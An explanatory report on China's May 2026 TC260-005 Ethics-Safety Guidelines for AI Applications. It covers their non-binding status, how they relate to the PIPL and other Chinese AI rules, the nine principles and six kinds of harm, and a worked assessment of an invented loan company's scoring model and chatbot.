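# China's 2026 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications

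## What China published in May 2026

The Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 (人工智能应用伦理安全指引1.0) are a Chinese reference document on how to build, offer and use AI without causing ethical harm. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, released them on 19 May 2026 under the number TC260-005. The release took place at a sub-forum of the annual China Internet Civilization Conference in Nanning, Guangxi. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), a China Daily report, gives the official description of the text as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The text is guidance, and any penalties come from other Chinese laws and rules.

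The guidelines call throughout for human leadership, meaning that people, not AI systems, keep the final say over an application. TC260 wants mechanisms for control, emergency response and intervention in place at key stages, and it warns against letting AI replace too much human decision-making. The guidelines also advise users to treat AI as a tool that assists real life, not as a substitute for other people. They advise providers of information services to guard against "information cocoons", the narrow range of content that a recommendation system can produce, and against a decline in their users' own thinking. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, reported a further provision on open source, in which TC260 encourages open access to AI models, tool components and evaluation benchmarks.

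*SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) offers a European reading with a slightly different emphasis. It is a notice of the release from SESEC, a project through which the European Commission and European standards bodies follow standardisation in China. According to SESEC, the guidelines put national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being. SESEC also describes the intended readers as companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, that want to avoid both social harm and compliance costs. TC260 plans regular updates, which explains the "1.0".

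The guidelines have several names in English. "Ethics-safety" translates 伦理安全, TC260's term for preventing ethical harm from AI. Because 安全 covers both safety and security, some translators write "ethical security" instead. TC260 also appears under an older name, the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee.

### TC260 and its kinds of document

TC260 is a standards committee with no regulatory powers. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) records that the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards authority, formed it. Its work on AI also brings it close to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The clearest evidence is in a separate TC260 document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a survey of AI risks and countermeasures released in September. The preface states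 that TC260 organised the drafting under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the regulator's data and technology centre among the participants. The evidence for the May guidelines is thinner. Jiang and Shi name no part of the Cyberspace Administration among the drafters, but they list only some of the drafters. It seems fair to treat the guidelines as close to the regulator's thinking, but not as an order from it.

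The status of a Chinese standards document is usually clear from its number. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, such as GB 46864, on wiping information from electronic products, which appears on the agenda of a May 2026 TC260 event published by SESEC (2026). GB/T marks a recommended standard (the T is for *tuijian*, "recommend"), which companies may adopt. Most of TC260's output seems to be of this kind. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists, for example, GB/T 46068-2025, on security certification for sending personal information across borders.

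TC260-005 has neither prefix. It belongs to the same number series as TC260-003, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), which covers generative AI services and is labeled 技术文件 ("technical document") on its cover. TC260 published TC260-005 in its own name, whereas national standards come from the state standards authorities.

SESEC calls the May guidelines a "practice guideline", but that is strictly the name of another series. *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a January draft on the security of AI applications, defines practice guides as standards-related technical documents that TC260's secretariat organises and issues. Their numbers begin with TC260-PG. Neither kind of document is a national standard, so the difference matters little in law, but it can matter for filing and citation. The January draft has almost the same Chinese title as the May guidelines, without the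 two characters for "ethics" (伦理), so a compliance team could easily pick up the wrong one.

A technical document can gain authority after it is issued, as TC260-003 did. According to SESEC (2024), it supplied the standard for a security assessment that Article 17 of China's interim rules on generative AI already required. About fourteen months after TC260 issued it, the state standards authorities published a national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is uncertain whether TC260-005 will follow the same path. An assessor can check a product against TC260-003's requirements for training data, models and security measures, but much of TC260-005 consists of principles that someone would first have to turn into tests.

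### Five weeks from draft to final text

TC260 opened the draft for comment on 17 April 2026 and set a deadline of 26 April, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). The public had ten days to respond, counting both ends. The final text followed 23 days after the deadline, with revisions. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists six principles in the April draft, and the final version has nine. Commentary from April is therefore a poor guide to the exact wording in force since May.

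The drafters included Tsinghua University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the technology companies Alibaba and Huawei, and the AI model developer DeepSeek. Some of the companies that the guidelines address therefore helped write them, which is ordinary practice in standards work. The drafters of the January practice guide also included Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business, with the Standardization Institute listed first. Company involvement probably makes the advice more workable for large developers, but it also gives outsiders some reason to look closely at how demanding the advice is.

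Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the Standardization Institute, explained the drafters' reasoning to China Daily. He argued that AI applications that used to generate content now assist with decisions and control other systems, and that AI agents, which plan and carry out series of actions, make these applications more autonomous and harder to follow. As a result, he said, job losses, questions about who is responsible for decisions, and emotional dependence on AI have become more prominent, putting pressure on human agency, social trust and public order. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards-setting body issues draft AI ethics guidelines* (2026) had already reported that generative AI and autonomous agents prompted the April draft.

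Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law and governance at China University of Political Science and Law, stressed the relationship between people and machines. Zhang said that AI is now part of production and daily life, and that the guidelines offer detailed ways to prevent ethical harm there without weakening human leadership. Zhang added that the drafters considered AI's use of energy and resources, a subject many readers would not expect in a document from a cybersecurity committee.

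Both statements are useful as a record of intent but less useful as evidence about the quality of the guidelines. Jiang and Shi quote three people, two of whom work for organisations that took part in the drafting, and none of the three criticises the guidelines.

### The layout and the three roles

The April draft had six parts, according to LexisNexis: the scope of application, normative references, terms and definitions, the ethics-safety impacts of AI, concepts and principles, and the guidelines themselves. The final text appears to keep this order. *National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity* (Mok, 2026), an entry in the legal journal China Law & Practice, lists chapter 6 of the final version as "Ethics-Safety Guidelines", with the general guidelines in section 6.1.

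TC260's official interpretation, a short explanation the committee posted on social media, gives the most direct account of what the final chapters contain. It is available in an unofficial English version, SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). According to the interpretation, the chapter on impacts covers six kinds of ethical effect, from a challenge to human control to strain on the environment. The chapter of advice contains general guidelines for everybody, followed by separate advice for each of three roles. The general guidelines set minimum requirements (keep human control, prevent misuse of data, attend to vulnerable groups) and give advice for five settings where mistakes do the most harm: life and health, social governance, information and news, knowledge production, and finance.

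The official interpretation defines the roles by what people do:

- A **developer** builds applications. The work includes technological innovation and the repeated revision of algorithms.
- A **service provider** offers services to "specific entities", in the English translation. In practice this means whoever makes an application available to others.
- A **user** is a person who uses an AI system, product or service at work or in daily life.

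The definitions are based on activities, so one organisation can hold more than one role. A company that builds a medical-advice chatbot and runs it for hospitals is both developer and service provider, and a nurse who consults the chatbot is a user. The definitions fit less well when an employer buys a finished tool for its staff. The employer has not built the tool, and it is hardly a "person who uses" it in the way its employees are. Arguably it is their service provider, at least where it decides how they may use the tool and whether they can refuse it. The official interpretation does not settle this, so the employer would do well to record which role it has assumed and why.

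TC260 offers the guidelines as a reference for regulators, industry associations and third parties such as testing institutions, but does not assign them a role of their own.

### Is this the first ethics guidance for the whole life cycle?

In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, the lawyer Barbara Li called the guidelines "the first comprehensive guidance targeting ethics issues across the entire AI lifecycle". That lifecycle runs from research and development through deployment to everyday use. In Li's view, earlier Chinese documents fell short because they were soft law, applied only to certain sectors, or dealt with ethics piecemeal, under algorithms and data protection. The claim matters to companies that have to decide whether the guidelines are something new or a revision of what they should have been doing for years.

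Building ethics into the full life cycle of AI (全生命周期), which Li treats as new in 2026, was already an aim of China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. An expert committee published the norms on 25 September 2021 to put its 2019 governance principles into practice. The Chinese text, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), opens with this aim. It sets six basic requirements, including that AI stay controllable and trustworthy, and eighteen specific ones for four activities: management, research and development, supply, and use. Management includes policymaking, technical standard-setting, and supervision. In that respect the norms reach further than the 2026 guidelines, which give the authorities no role.

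TC260 had already addressed many of these issues itself. On 5 January 2021 it issued a guide to preventing ethical risks from AI, which SESEC (2021) described as covering research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use. *China “standardises” AI ethics*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, highlights several of the guide's concrete recommendations: developers should document key decisions such as the choice of datasets, organisations should set up ways for people to intervene, and nobody should make AI the sole basis for decisions in finance, health, welfare, education or public services. A company that followed this advice in 2021 already has much of what TC260 now asks for in place.

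Li is correct that the older texts were soft law. The English translation of the 2021 norms, National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), includes a translators' note that the document specifies no enforcement and mentions no punishments. But the 2026 guidelines, a reference document from a standards committee, are no different in this respect. Li's charge of narrow scope is doubtful for their nearest predecessor, the trial measures on the ethics review of AI technology that ten government departments issued on 2 April 2026, nearly seven weeks before the release in Nanning. Li counts these measures among the limited earlier efforts, but SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) describes them as a framework for all AI activities.

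The claim is easier to defend if it covers only regulations, and not the non-binding texts of 2019 and 2021. Sarah Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, also written for IAPP, observes that China's earlier AI regulations, such as the interim rules on generative AI, concentrated on content, algorithms and data and gave "only limited guidance on AI ethics", on agents and on human-like AI. TC260's additions in May 2026 mostly updated the guidance for products that are new or have spread quickly. Li reports that the guidelines extend to AI agents and humanoid AI, and the advice to users on emotional services concerns companions and chatbots, whose use Zhao says has grown rapidly.

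On 30 November 2026, after TC260 had published its guidance on humanoid AI, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued separate ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. 温 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* that these also require developers to uphold human leadership, with effective supervision and the means to pause or stop a robot. Members of the AI ethics subcommittee of a national ethics committee wrote them, so a company that builds robots in China now has to reconcile ethics guidance from two bodies.

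## Who the guidelines apply to and what the law already requires

Anyone who applies the guidelines first has to work out which role or roles they hold and which pieces of advice are also duties under Chinese law. The example here is an invented loan company with about thirty employees and a website where people in China apply for small loans. Its engineers built a model that scores each application, automatically rejects the weakest and passes the rest to a loan officer. The company also has a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions, such as which documents are missing or why a loan was refused. The assistant runs on a large language model rented from a bigger firm.

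### One company, several roles

The company is a developer because its engineers built the scoring model and keep revising it. It is also a service provider because it offers the finished application to the public. The chat assistant is a slightly harder case because another firm trained the language model. But the official interpretation, in SESEC's translation, ties the developer's role to building an application, which the company did when it wrote the assistant's instructions, chose the documents it draws on and connected it to the website. The company is therefore the assistant's developer too, even though it cannot change the underlying model. It needs information from the supplier about anything that depends on the model's training, and should request it before signing the contract.

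Loan officers are users at work, and applicants who chat with the assistant are users in daily life. The company should follow two of the three sets of advice itself and pass the third on to its staff. Loan officers have little reason to doubt the score if they have never heard how often it is wrong.

The roles can change when the business changes. If the company sells the application to a bank, which offers it to its own customers, the bank becomes their service provider and the company remains the developer. If the company also hosts and runs the software, it is both the developer and, arguably, still a service provider, with the bank as its client. The contract should then state who can switch the model off and who answers complaints, because each firm could otherwise assume that the other is responsible.

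Some people affected by an AI application have none of the three roles, such as a guarantor whose payment history feeds into the score but who may never open the website. According to LexisNexis's summary, the April draft also addressed "other relevant entities", but only those that carry out ethics-safety work, such as an outside auditor. Data protection law protects the guarantor instead, because it covers anyone whose information a company handles.

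### Advice or obligation?

SESEC states that the guidelines do "not create new rules" and build on existing law and common industry practice. Li, however, writes that developers are "required" to follow the principles and that service providers "must introduce compulsory human oversight" in high-risk settings, including finance. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft also refers to requirements. A loan company that took this wording literally would conclude that it breaks the law whenever its model rejects a loan application without human involvement.

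SESEC is right about the guidelines' legal force. The Chinese title uses the word 指引 ("guidance"), whereas ministries usually name binding texts 规定 ("provisions") or 办法 ("measures"). The passage closest to Li's claim in *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) is also milder, where the document "urges" the parties to keep human judgment and intervention at key stages.

The verbs in the guidelines are weak evidence of whether they are binding. Mok's translation of the final version uses "should" for the advice to avoid blind reliance on AI and retain human judgment. Chinese standards use 应 for a requirement and 宜 for a recommendation, and "should" can translate either. Even 应, in a voluntary document, only marks what readers must do to conform to that document. For example, TC260-003, on generative AI, is voluntary but uses 应 throughout.

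Whether a text can create administrative penalties depends on who issued it. Under Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create them. A standards committee can't issue any of these, so no regulator can fine the loan company merely for departing from TC260-005.

Li's wording is still somewhat useful as a guide to content because some of it matches real duties. For example, Li writes that developers must satisfy security assessment requirements, and a binding regulation does require such an assessment for many generative AI services. However, the general law on automated decisions does not require human oversight of every high-risk financial decision. For each piece of advice, the company can ask whether the duty would remain if TC260 withdrew the guidelines.

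### The binding rules behind the advice

On personal information and intellectual property, the official interpretation leaves the matter to existing law. The same approach works for automated decisions, algorithms and labelling, the other topics that SESEC names. Most of the rules are in four texts:

- the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021;
- the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022;
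- the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023;
- the measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025.

| Topic in the guidelines | Binding rule | Main duty | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | PIPL, Arts. 6, 13, 28–29, 55–56 | Collect only what the purpose needs, on a legal basis. Obtain separate consent where sensitive data rest on consent. Assess the impact before using automated decisions and keep the record for three years. | Bank account details are sensitive data. The scoring model needs an impact assessment before launch. |
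| Automated decisions | PIPL, Art. 24 | Keep decisions transparent and results fair. For decisions with a major effect, explain them on request and respect a refusal of purely automated decision-making. | A rejected applicant can ask for reasons and for a person to decide. |
| Recommendation algorithms | Provisions on recommendation algorithms, Arts. 16, 17, 21, 24 | Tell users about the algorithm, let them switch personal recommendations off, and avoid unreasonable differences in price. Some services must file their algorithm. | Relevant if the website ranks loan offers or pushes them to visitors. |
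| Generative AI services | Interim measures, Arts. 4, 7, 14, 15, 17 | Use lawful training data, prevent discrimination, deal with illegal output and handle complaints. Some services need a security assessment and a filing. | Covers the public chat assistant. |
| Labelling of AI content | Labelling measures, Arts. 4–5; mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 | Show users a visible label and put a hidden one in the metadata of generated files. | A notice in the chat window, and metadata in any letter the assistant produces. |
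| Intellectual property | Interim measures, Arts. 4 and 7; Copyright Law, Arts. 10, 52–53 | Respect others' rights in training and in use. | Mostly the supplier's concern, unless the company trains the model further on copied material. |

Article 24 of the PIPL matters most to the loan company. Article 73's definition of automated decision-making mentions the analysis of a person's credit status, so the scoring model clearly qualifies. A loan refusal will usually count as a decision with a "major effect", although the law does not define that phrase. The applicant may then demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The company therefore needs a loan officer with the authority and information to decide such a case again.

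The guidelines go further than this. Article 24 relies on applicants to invoke their right, and many will not know they have it. TC260 wants people to keep judgment and control at key stages from the start. A company that lets its model reject requests and reviews the rejections only when someone complains may comply with the law but not with the guidelines. The consequences also differ. Under Article 66 of the PIPL, serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

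Article 2 of the interim measures on generative AI exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would not cover an assistant that only summarised files for loan officers, but they cover this one because it talks to applicants. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have read that phrase broadly for public chatbots, so it may include one that answers loan questions. An application that calls a model which has already completed its filing can normally use a simpler registration with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration. The company should ask its supplier for the model's filing number and then ask the local branch about registration.

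Separate rules on human-like chatbots probably matter only if the assistant starts to behave like a companion.

In June 2026, the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidelines on AI in banking and insurance, with stricter management for riskier uses (China Daily, 2026). Both this text and TC260's document are called "guidelines" in English, but this one comes from the authority that supervises banks and insurers, so they will find it hard to ignore. The loan company is neither a bank nor an insurer, but if a bank funds its loans or buys its software, the bank will probably write some of these expectations into the contract.

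Some of these duties also apply to companies outside China. Article 3 extends the PIPL to foreign firms that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. A lender in Singapore with applicants in Shenzhen therefore has the same Article 24 duties as the example company.

### The ethics review measures

The April 2026 trial measures on ethics review are easy to confuse with TC260's guidelines because English-language state media call them a "trial guideline", as in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures differ in that government departments issued and supervise them. According to SESEC, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the overall system, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other authorities handle implementation and supervision for AI.

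Whether a project needs review depends on what it does and what could go wrong. SESEC reports that the measures apply to AI research, technological development and similar activities in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Its description includes no exemption based on size. The loan company develops technology, and its scoring model could treat some groups of applicants unfairly. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination among the reasons for the measures. The company would be prudent to treat the scoring model as subject to review. The case for reviewing the chat assistant is weaker, unless its answers influence who applies or on what terms.

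China's general measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, make universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own projects. An organisation that does AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, and one without a committee must commission a qualified committee elsewhere. Wei Yiming, an industry and IT expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), described the April measures as an extension and refinement of this framework. A firm with thirty employees would probably choose an outside committee. Before its model goes live, it should confirm with the local authorities which committees they accept.

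According to Xinhua, a review focuses on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the technology is controllable and trustworthy. It also covers details such as the criteria for selecting training data. The loan company would therefore have to explain why it trained the model on past lending decisions, which may reflect the prejudices of earlier loan officers.

The draft of the measures contained a stricter track for some projects. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* lists three kinds of work for which outside experts would have to reconsider the first review:

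- systems that merge people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models that can mobilise public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or personal health.

A loan model fits none of these well. The draft also called for follow-up reviews at least every 12 months for approved projects and every 6 months for those on the stricter track, and it normally limited emergency reviews to 72 hours. Companies can use these figures for planning but should check them against the final Chinese text before relying on them.

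An organisation could use one file of evidence, organised by principle, to support both a mandatory ethics review and a voluntary claim to follow TC260-005, because the principles largely overlap. Article 3 of the draft measures lists eight principles, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Six of them appear almost word for word among the nine in TC260-005: human well-being, the right to life, fairness, control of risks, transparency, and controllability. The draft measures also include intellectual property and accountability, while TC260-005 includes privacy, cooperative governance and shared benefits.

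### The opinions on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, eleven days before TC260 released its guidelines, Chinese authorities issued opinions on AI agents that set out 19 scenarios. "Opinions" (意见) are policy documents that departments use to announce a direction and divide up the work. Neither opinions nor TC260 can create fines, but opinions show which uses officials are watching, and later rules often take a similar approach.

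The loan company should first work out whether it has an agent. A model that returns a score does not plan or carry out a series of actions, and neither does an assistant that only answers questions. An assistant does carry out a series of actions if the company lets it fetch bank statements, fill in the application, request a credit report and submit the result for scoring. In that case, the company should compare this use with the 19 scenarios and record which steps the agent may take without approval.

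Technical standards for agents are likely to follow. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, describes a report that proposes eight new standards for agent security, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. They cover areas such as security testing, connections between agents, and the classification of agent applications. According to the article, a basic framework standard is the most likely early result. It adds that TC260's 2026 work plan had already made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards.

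### How a voluntary text can harden

TC260-003 shows how a committee document can become hard to avoid in practice. Article 17 of the interim measures did not specify how to test a model, and in February 2024 TC260-003 supplied figures that an official could check. A provider should not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider should also test the model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers should be acceptable.

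Under TC260-003, providers are also supposed to carry out the document's assessment and submit the report when they file their service with the regulator. The document was nominally voluntary, but providers had to file, and filing required a report. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Local branches had registered another 105 applications that relied on models already on file.

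The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it did not make the requirements mandatory by itself. The pressure on providers came mainly from the filing process, which had used the text while it was still a committee document.

TC260-005 would need a similar link to an official procedure, most plausibly the ethics review measures. These already require some organisations to judge fairness and controllability, and SESEC reports that they call for a fuller set of supporting standards. An ethics committee looking for a checklist could well turn to TC260's text, or to a more precise standard based on it. TC260 has the capacity to produce one. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, with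 more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations.

The loan company can watch for the guidelines becoming binding by checking whether filing forms, ethics committee templates or licence conditions begin to cite TC260-005 by number. It should also read its contracts, because a bank that buys the software can make the guidelines binding on the company long before any regulator does. If the company promises "compliance with TC260-005" in a contract, departing from the guidelines becomes a breach of that contract. Since many of the provisions are broad principles, the company would do better to promise specific steps, such as a loan officer's review of every automatic rejection within a fixed number of days.

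## Assessing the ethical effects of an application

A company has to know what could go wrong with its application, and for whom, before it can promise specific steps. TC260 offers two lists to help with this: six kinds of harm and nine principles. The official interpretation doesn't include a method for using either list, so the company has to supply one.

### Six kinds of harm

Two English accounts of the harms differ on the third. In SESEC's translation of TC260's official interpretation, it concerns individual perceptions and social values and results in "overreliance and disconnection". Li calls it "misinformation and knowledge distortion". TC260's interpretation carries more weight than Li's short column, and it better fits Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft, which gives the third risk as "social disengagement". Li's version still has some basis in the final text, which,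 according to Jiang and Shi, includes a warning to information services against "cognitive misleading". An assessor should therefore look for both false beliefs and unhealthy dependence under this heading.

In the official interpretation's order, with invented examples, the harms are:

1. A challenge to human control. Hospital staff stop questioning the software that ranks emergency patients, and nobody notices when it starts to rank them badly.
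2. Disruption of public order. Someone clones a bank manager's voice to announce that a branch has run out of cash, and hundreds of customers rush to withdraw their savings.
3. Damage to people's thinking and to social values. Pupils learn a false version of a historical event from a study app and no longer check it against a book. Emotional dependence on a chatbot also belongs here.
4. Discrimination and polarisation. A recruitment model marks women down because the firm mostly hired men in the past, or a video feed shows men and women the angriest posts about each other.
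5. Harm to life, health and basic rights. A symptom checker tells a man with chest pains to lie down, or its operator leaks his answers.
6. Strain on the environment. An online shop uses a very large model to sort millions of emails that a small one could sort with far less electricity.

Some events fit two headings. Leaking a list of HIV patients, for example, violates their privacy and may also cause some of them to lose their jobs. The assessor can list such an event under either heading, as long as the assessment includes it.

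### Nine principles, and what changed after April

The table matches each of the nine principles with the closest principle in Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft. The nine principles and their explanations come from the official interpretation, and the examples are again invented.

| Principle | TC260's gloss | April draft | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | AI for good, with people at the centre | People-centred design | A lender tracks how many borrowers struggle to repay, as well as how many loans it sells. |
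| Right to life | Life above all else | None | A delivery platform relaxes its deadlines when riders start running red lights. |
| Fairness | No prejudice or discrimination | Fairness and justice | A hotel website offers new and returning customers the same price. |
| Reasonable control of risks | Prevent illegal activities and abuse | None | A voice-cloning service checks that the speaker has agreed. |
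| Openness and transparency | Clear and traceable | Transparency | An insurer tells a claimant that software assessed the damage, and records which version. |
| Privacy and security | Respect privacy boundaries | None | A translation app deletes recordings after translating them. |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Control remains with humans | Safety and controllability | A worker can stop a robot arm at any moment. |
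| Agile co-governance | Collaboration | Collaborative governance | Hospitals with the same diagnostic tool report its errors to each other and to the developer. |
| Inclusive and shared benefits | No monopolies | Inclusive benefit-sharing | A developer releases a speech model for a minority language that anyone can use. |

The principles on the right to life, control of risks, and privacy have no counterpart in the April summary. April's list probably did have six principles, because MLex lists the same six. TC260 does not seem to have dropped any of them. "People-centred" moved into the explanation of human well-being, and "trustworthiness" replaced "safety" in the principle on control. The three new principles may simply spell out what "safety" covered in April.

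The right to life and the reasonable control of risks had already appeared in the draft ethics review measures that CSET translated, and privacy was one of the six basic requirements in the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 text. TC260 probably used the comment period to bring its list into line with other official documents.

The nine do not include accountability, although it appears in the draft review measures, the 2021 norms and the November 2026 guidelines on intelligent robots, which People's Daily summarised. TC260's advice on traceability covers part of this. But a company can trace a faulty decision to a particular model version and still have nobody responsible for it, so its assessment should name a person who is.

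Strain on the environment is the clearest addition to the list of harms. It is not among the five risks in Digital Policy Alert's summary of the April draft, although LexisNexis reports that the draft called for proper management of AI's relationship with nature. The third harm seems to have broadened from social disengagement to how people think, and the fourth now mentions polarisation. These two changes are less certain because they depend on how different people summarised and translated the Chinese.

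Digital Policy Alert also mentions two pieces of advice in the April draft that are absent from the official interpretation of the final version: developers should not build applications mainly to replace human workers, and service providers should carry out ethics impact assessments. The interpretation is only about two pages long, so their absence does not prove that TC260 removed them. A company should check the Chinese text before citing either as current advice.

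### A procedure for the assessment

Even if TC260 no longer asks for an ethics impact assessment, the PIPL already requires many companies to write a similar document, an impact assessment for automated decisions. Under Article 56, this assessment must examine whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary; the effects on individuals and the security risks; and whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. A company can add an assessment of the six harms to that document instead of writing a second one.

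The sequence of steps below is ordinary assessment practice. TC260's guidance supplies some of the content.

1. Describe the use. Write down what the application decides or produces, which data it draws on, who can overrule it, and how people might misuse it. This step is ordinary practice.
2. List the people affected, including those who never touch the application. The list itself is ordinary practice, but attention to vulnerable groups is one of the minimum requirements in the official interpretation. SESEC names minors, the elderly and people with disabilities.
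3. Go through the six harms. This step comes from the guidelines. Where the assessor finds no harm under a heading, a sentence should explain why.
4. Rate likelihood and severity. TC260 wants risks controlled "appropriately", in SESEC's translation, but the official interpretation has no scale. Low, medium and high are enough for a small company. A larger one could consult the appendix on grading risks in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.
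5. Choose measures. The official interpretation suggests several, including a right to opt out, minimal collection of data, and a way to intervene in an emergency. Rate each risk again with the measures in place.
6. Record the decision. Traceability is part of TC260's advice to developers, and the April draft asked them to keep logs of design decisions. Ordinary practice adds the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the options that person turned down.
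7. Repeat the assessment after changes. LexisNexis reports that the April draft wanted ethics-safety built into the whole life cycle. The usual triggers for a new assessment are a new model version, new data, a new group of customers or a serious complaint.

Many risk registers convert the likelihood and severity ratings into numbers from 1 to 3 and multiply them. This fits TC260's principles poorly, because a minor nuisance that happens every day gets the same score (3 × 1) as an unlikely death (1 × 3), although the official interpretation puts life above all else. Requiring a measure for every high-severity risk, however unlikely, is safer.

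### The loan application, step by step

For the loan company, the first step is a short description of its scoring model and chat assistant. The second is a list of the people affected: applicants, guarantors, loan officers, and relatives who may end up repaying a loan. The company might then fill in the next three steps like this:

| Harm | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
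| Human control | Loan officers follow the score without reading the file | High | Medium | An officer reviews every automatic rejection and writes down a reason |
| Public order | Fraudsters copy the assistant to collect bank details | Low | High | Publish the genuine address and have fake sites taken down |
| Thinking and values | The assistant invents a reason for a refusal, and the applicant believes it | Medium | Medium | The assistant gives only reasons recorded in the file |
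| Discrimination | The model rejects too many older applicants | Unknown | High | A fairness check before launch and every quarter |
| Life and rights | Bank statements leak | Low | High | Delete statements after a fixed period |
| Environment | A large model answers routine questions | High | Low | Fixed answers to the most common questions |

Two people should fill in the ratings separately and then compare them, because an engineer and a loan officer will often disagree about what is likely. "Unknown" is an acceptable rating if the company then finds out.

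The company can check for discrimination by comparing approval rates across groups. Suppose it tried the model alongside its loan officers for three months, and the model approved 60 per cent of 800 applicants under 60 and 42 per cent of 200 applicants aged 60 or over. The gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 26 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70 (42 ÷ 60). Under a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule has no standing in Chinese law, but the company can use it to decide when to investigate further.

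The next thing to check is whether the two groups differ in something that bears on repayment, such as income:

| Approved | Under 60 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 375 of 500 (75%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Lower income | 105 of 300 (35%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| All | 480 of 800 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

Within each income band the gap is only 5 points. If the company had approved older applicants at the younger group's rate in each band, it would have approved 94 of them (45 + 49), or 47 per cent. Income therefore accounts for 13 points of the 18-point gap. The other 5 points amount to ten people, which could easily be due to chance, so the company should repeat the comparison when it has more applications.

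The model may still be unfair despite this result. For example, it may count salaries as income but overlook pensions, which would put many older applicants in the wrong band. An engineer could find that out by reading a few dozen files. The company should also compare repayment among the people it approved. If older borrowers repay more reliably than younger ones with the same score, the model is too strict with them. Like every such check on lending, this one is limited because the company cannot know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Finally, the company should count the model's automatic rejections separately from the loan officers' refusals, because improving the model will not remove prejudice among the staff.

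If pensions turn out to be the problem, the company might postpone the launch, correct the income data and repeat the count. It would record both sets of figures and the name of the manager who made the decision. It would repeat the assessment if, for example, it started lending in another province or the supplier replaced the language model behind the assistant.

### When principles conflict

The glosses in the official interpretation rank only one of the nine principles, the right to life. When other principles conflict, the company has to use its own judgment within the limits of the law.

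Transparency can conflict with privacy. Suppose the model rejects an applicant because her guarantor missed payments on another loan. She is entitled to an explanation under Article 24 of the PIPL, but a full one would reveal the guarantor's debts. The company could tell her that the guarantee did not meet its requirements and invite her to name someone else. She will probably guess the reason, so the company should warn guarantors beforehand that a refusal may reveal something about their credit.

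Fairness can also conflict with privacy. Every loan application contains the applicant's age, but the company would need health information to check for bias against disabled people, and the PIPL treats health information as sensitive. The company could ask applicants to volunteer this information with separate consent, and keep it where neither the model nor the loan officers can use it. If too few people volunteer, the record should state that the company has not tested for this bias, rather than that it found none.

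Too much transparency can also make risks harder to control, since a complete description of the fraud checks would help fraudsters. Here the company can tell applicants which kinds of information it checks and keep the exact thresholds to itself, but show everything to an auditor.

If an applicant told the chat assistant that he meant to kill himself over his debts, the priority for life would mean that the assistant should pass the conversation to a person immediately, even though he had not agreed to that. Article 13 of the PIPL also allows the use of personal information without consent when an emergency makes this necessary to protect someone's life.

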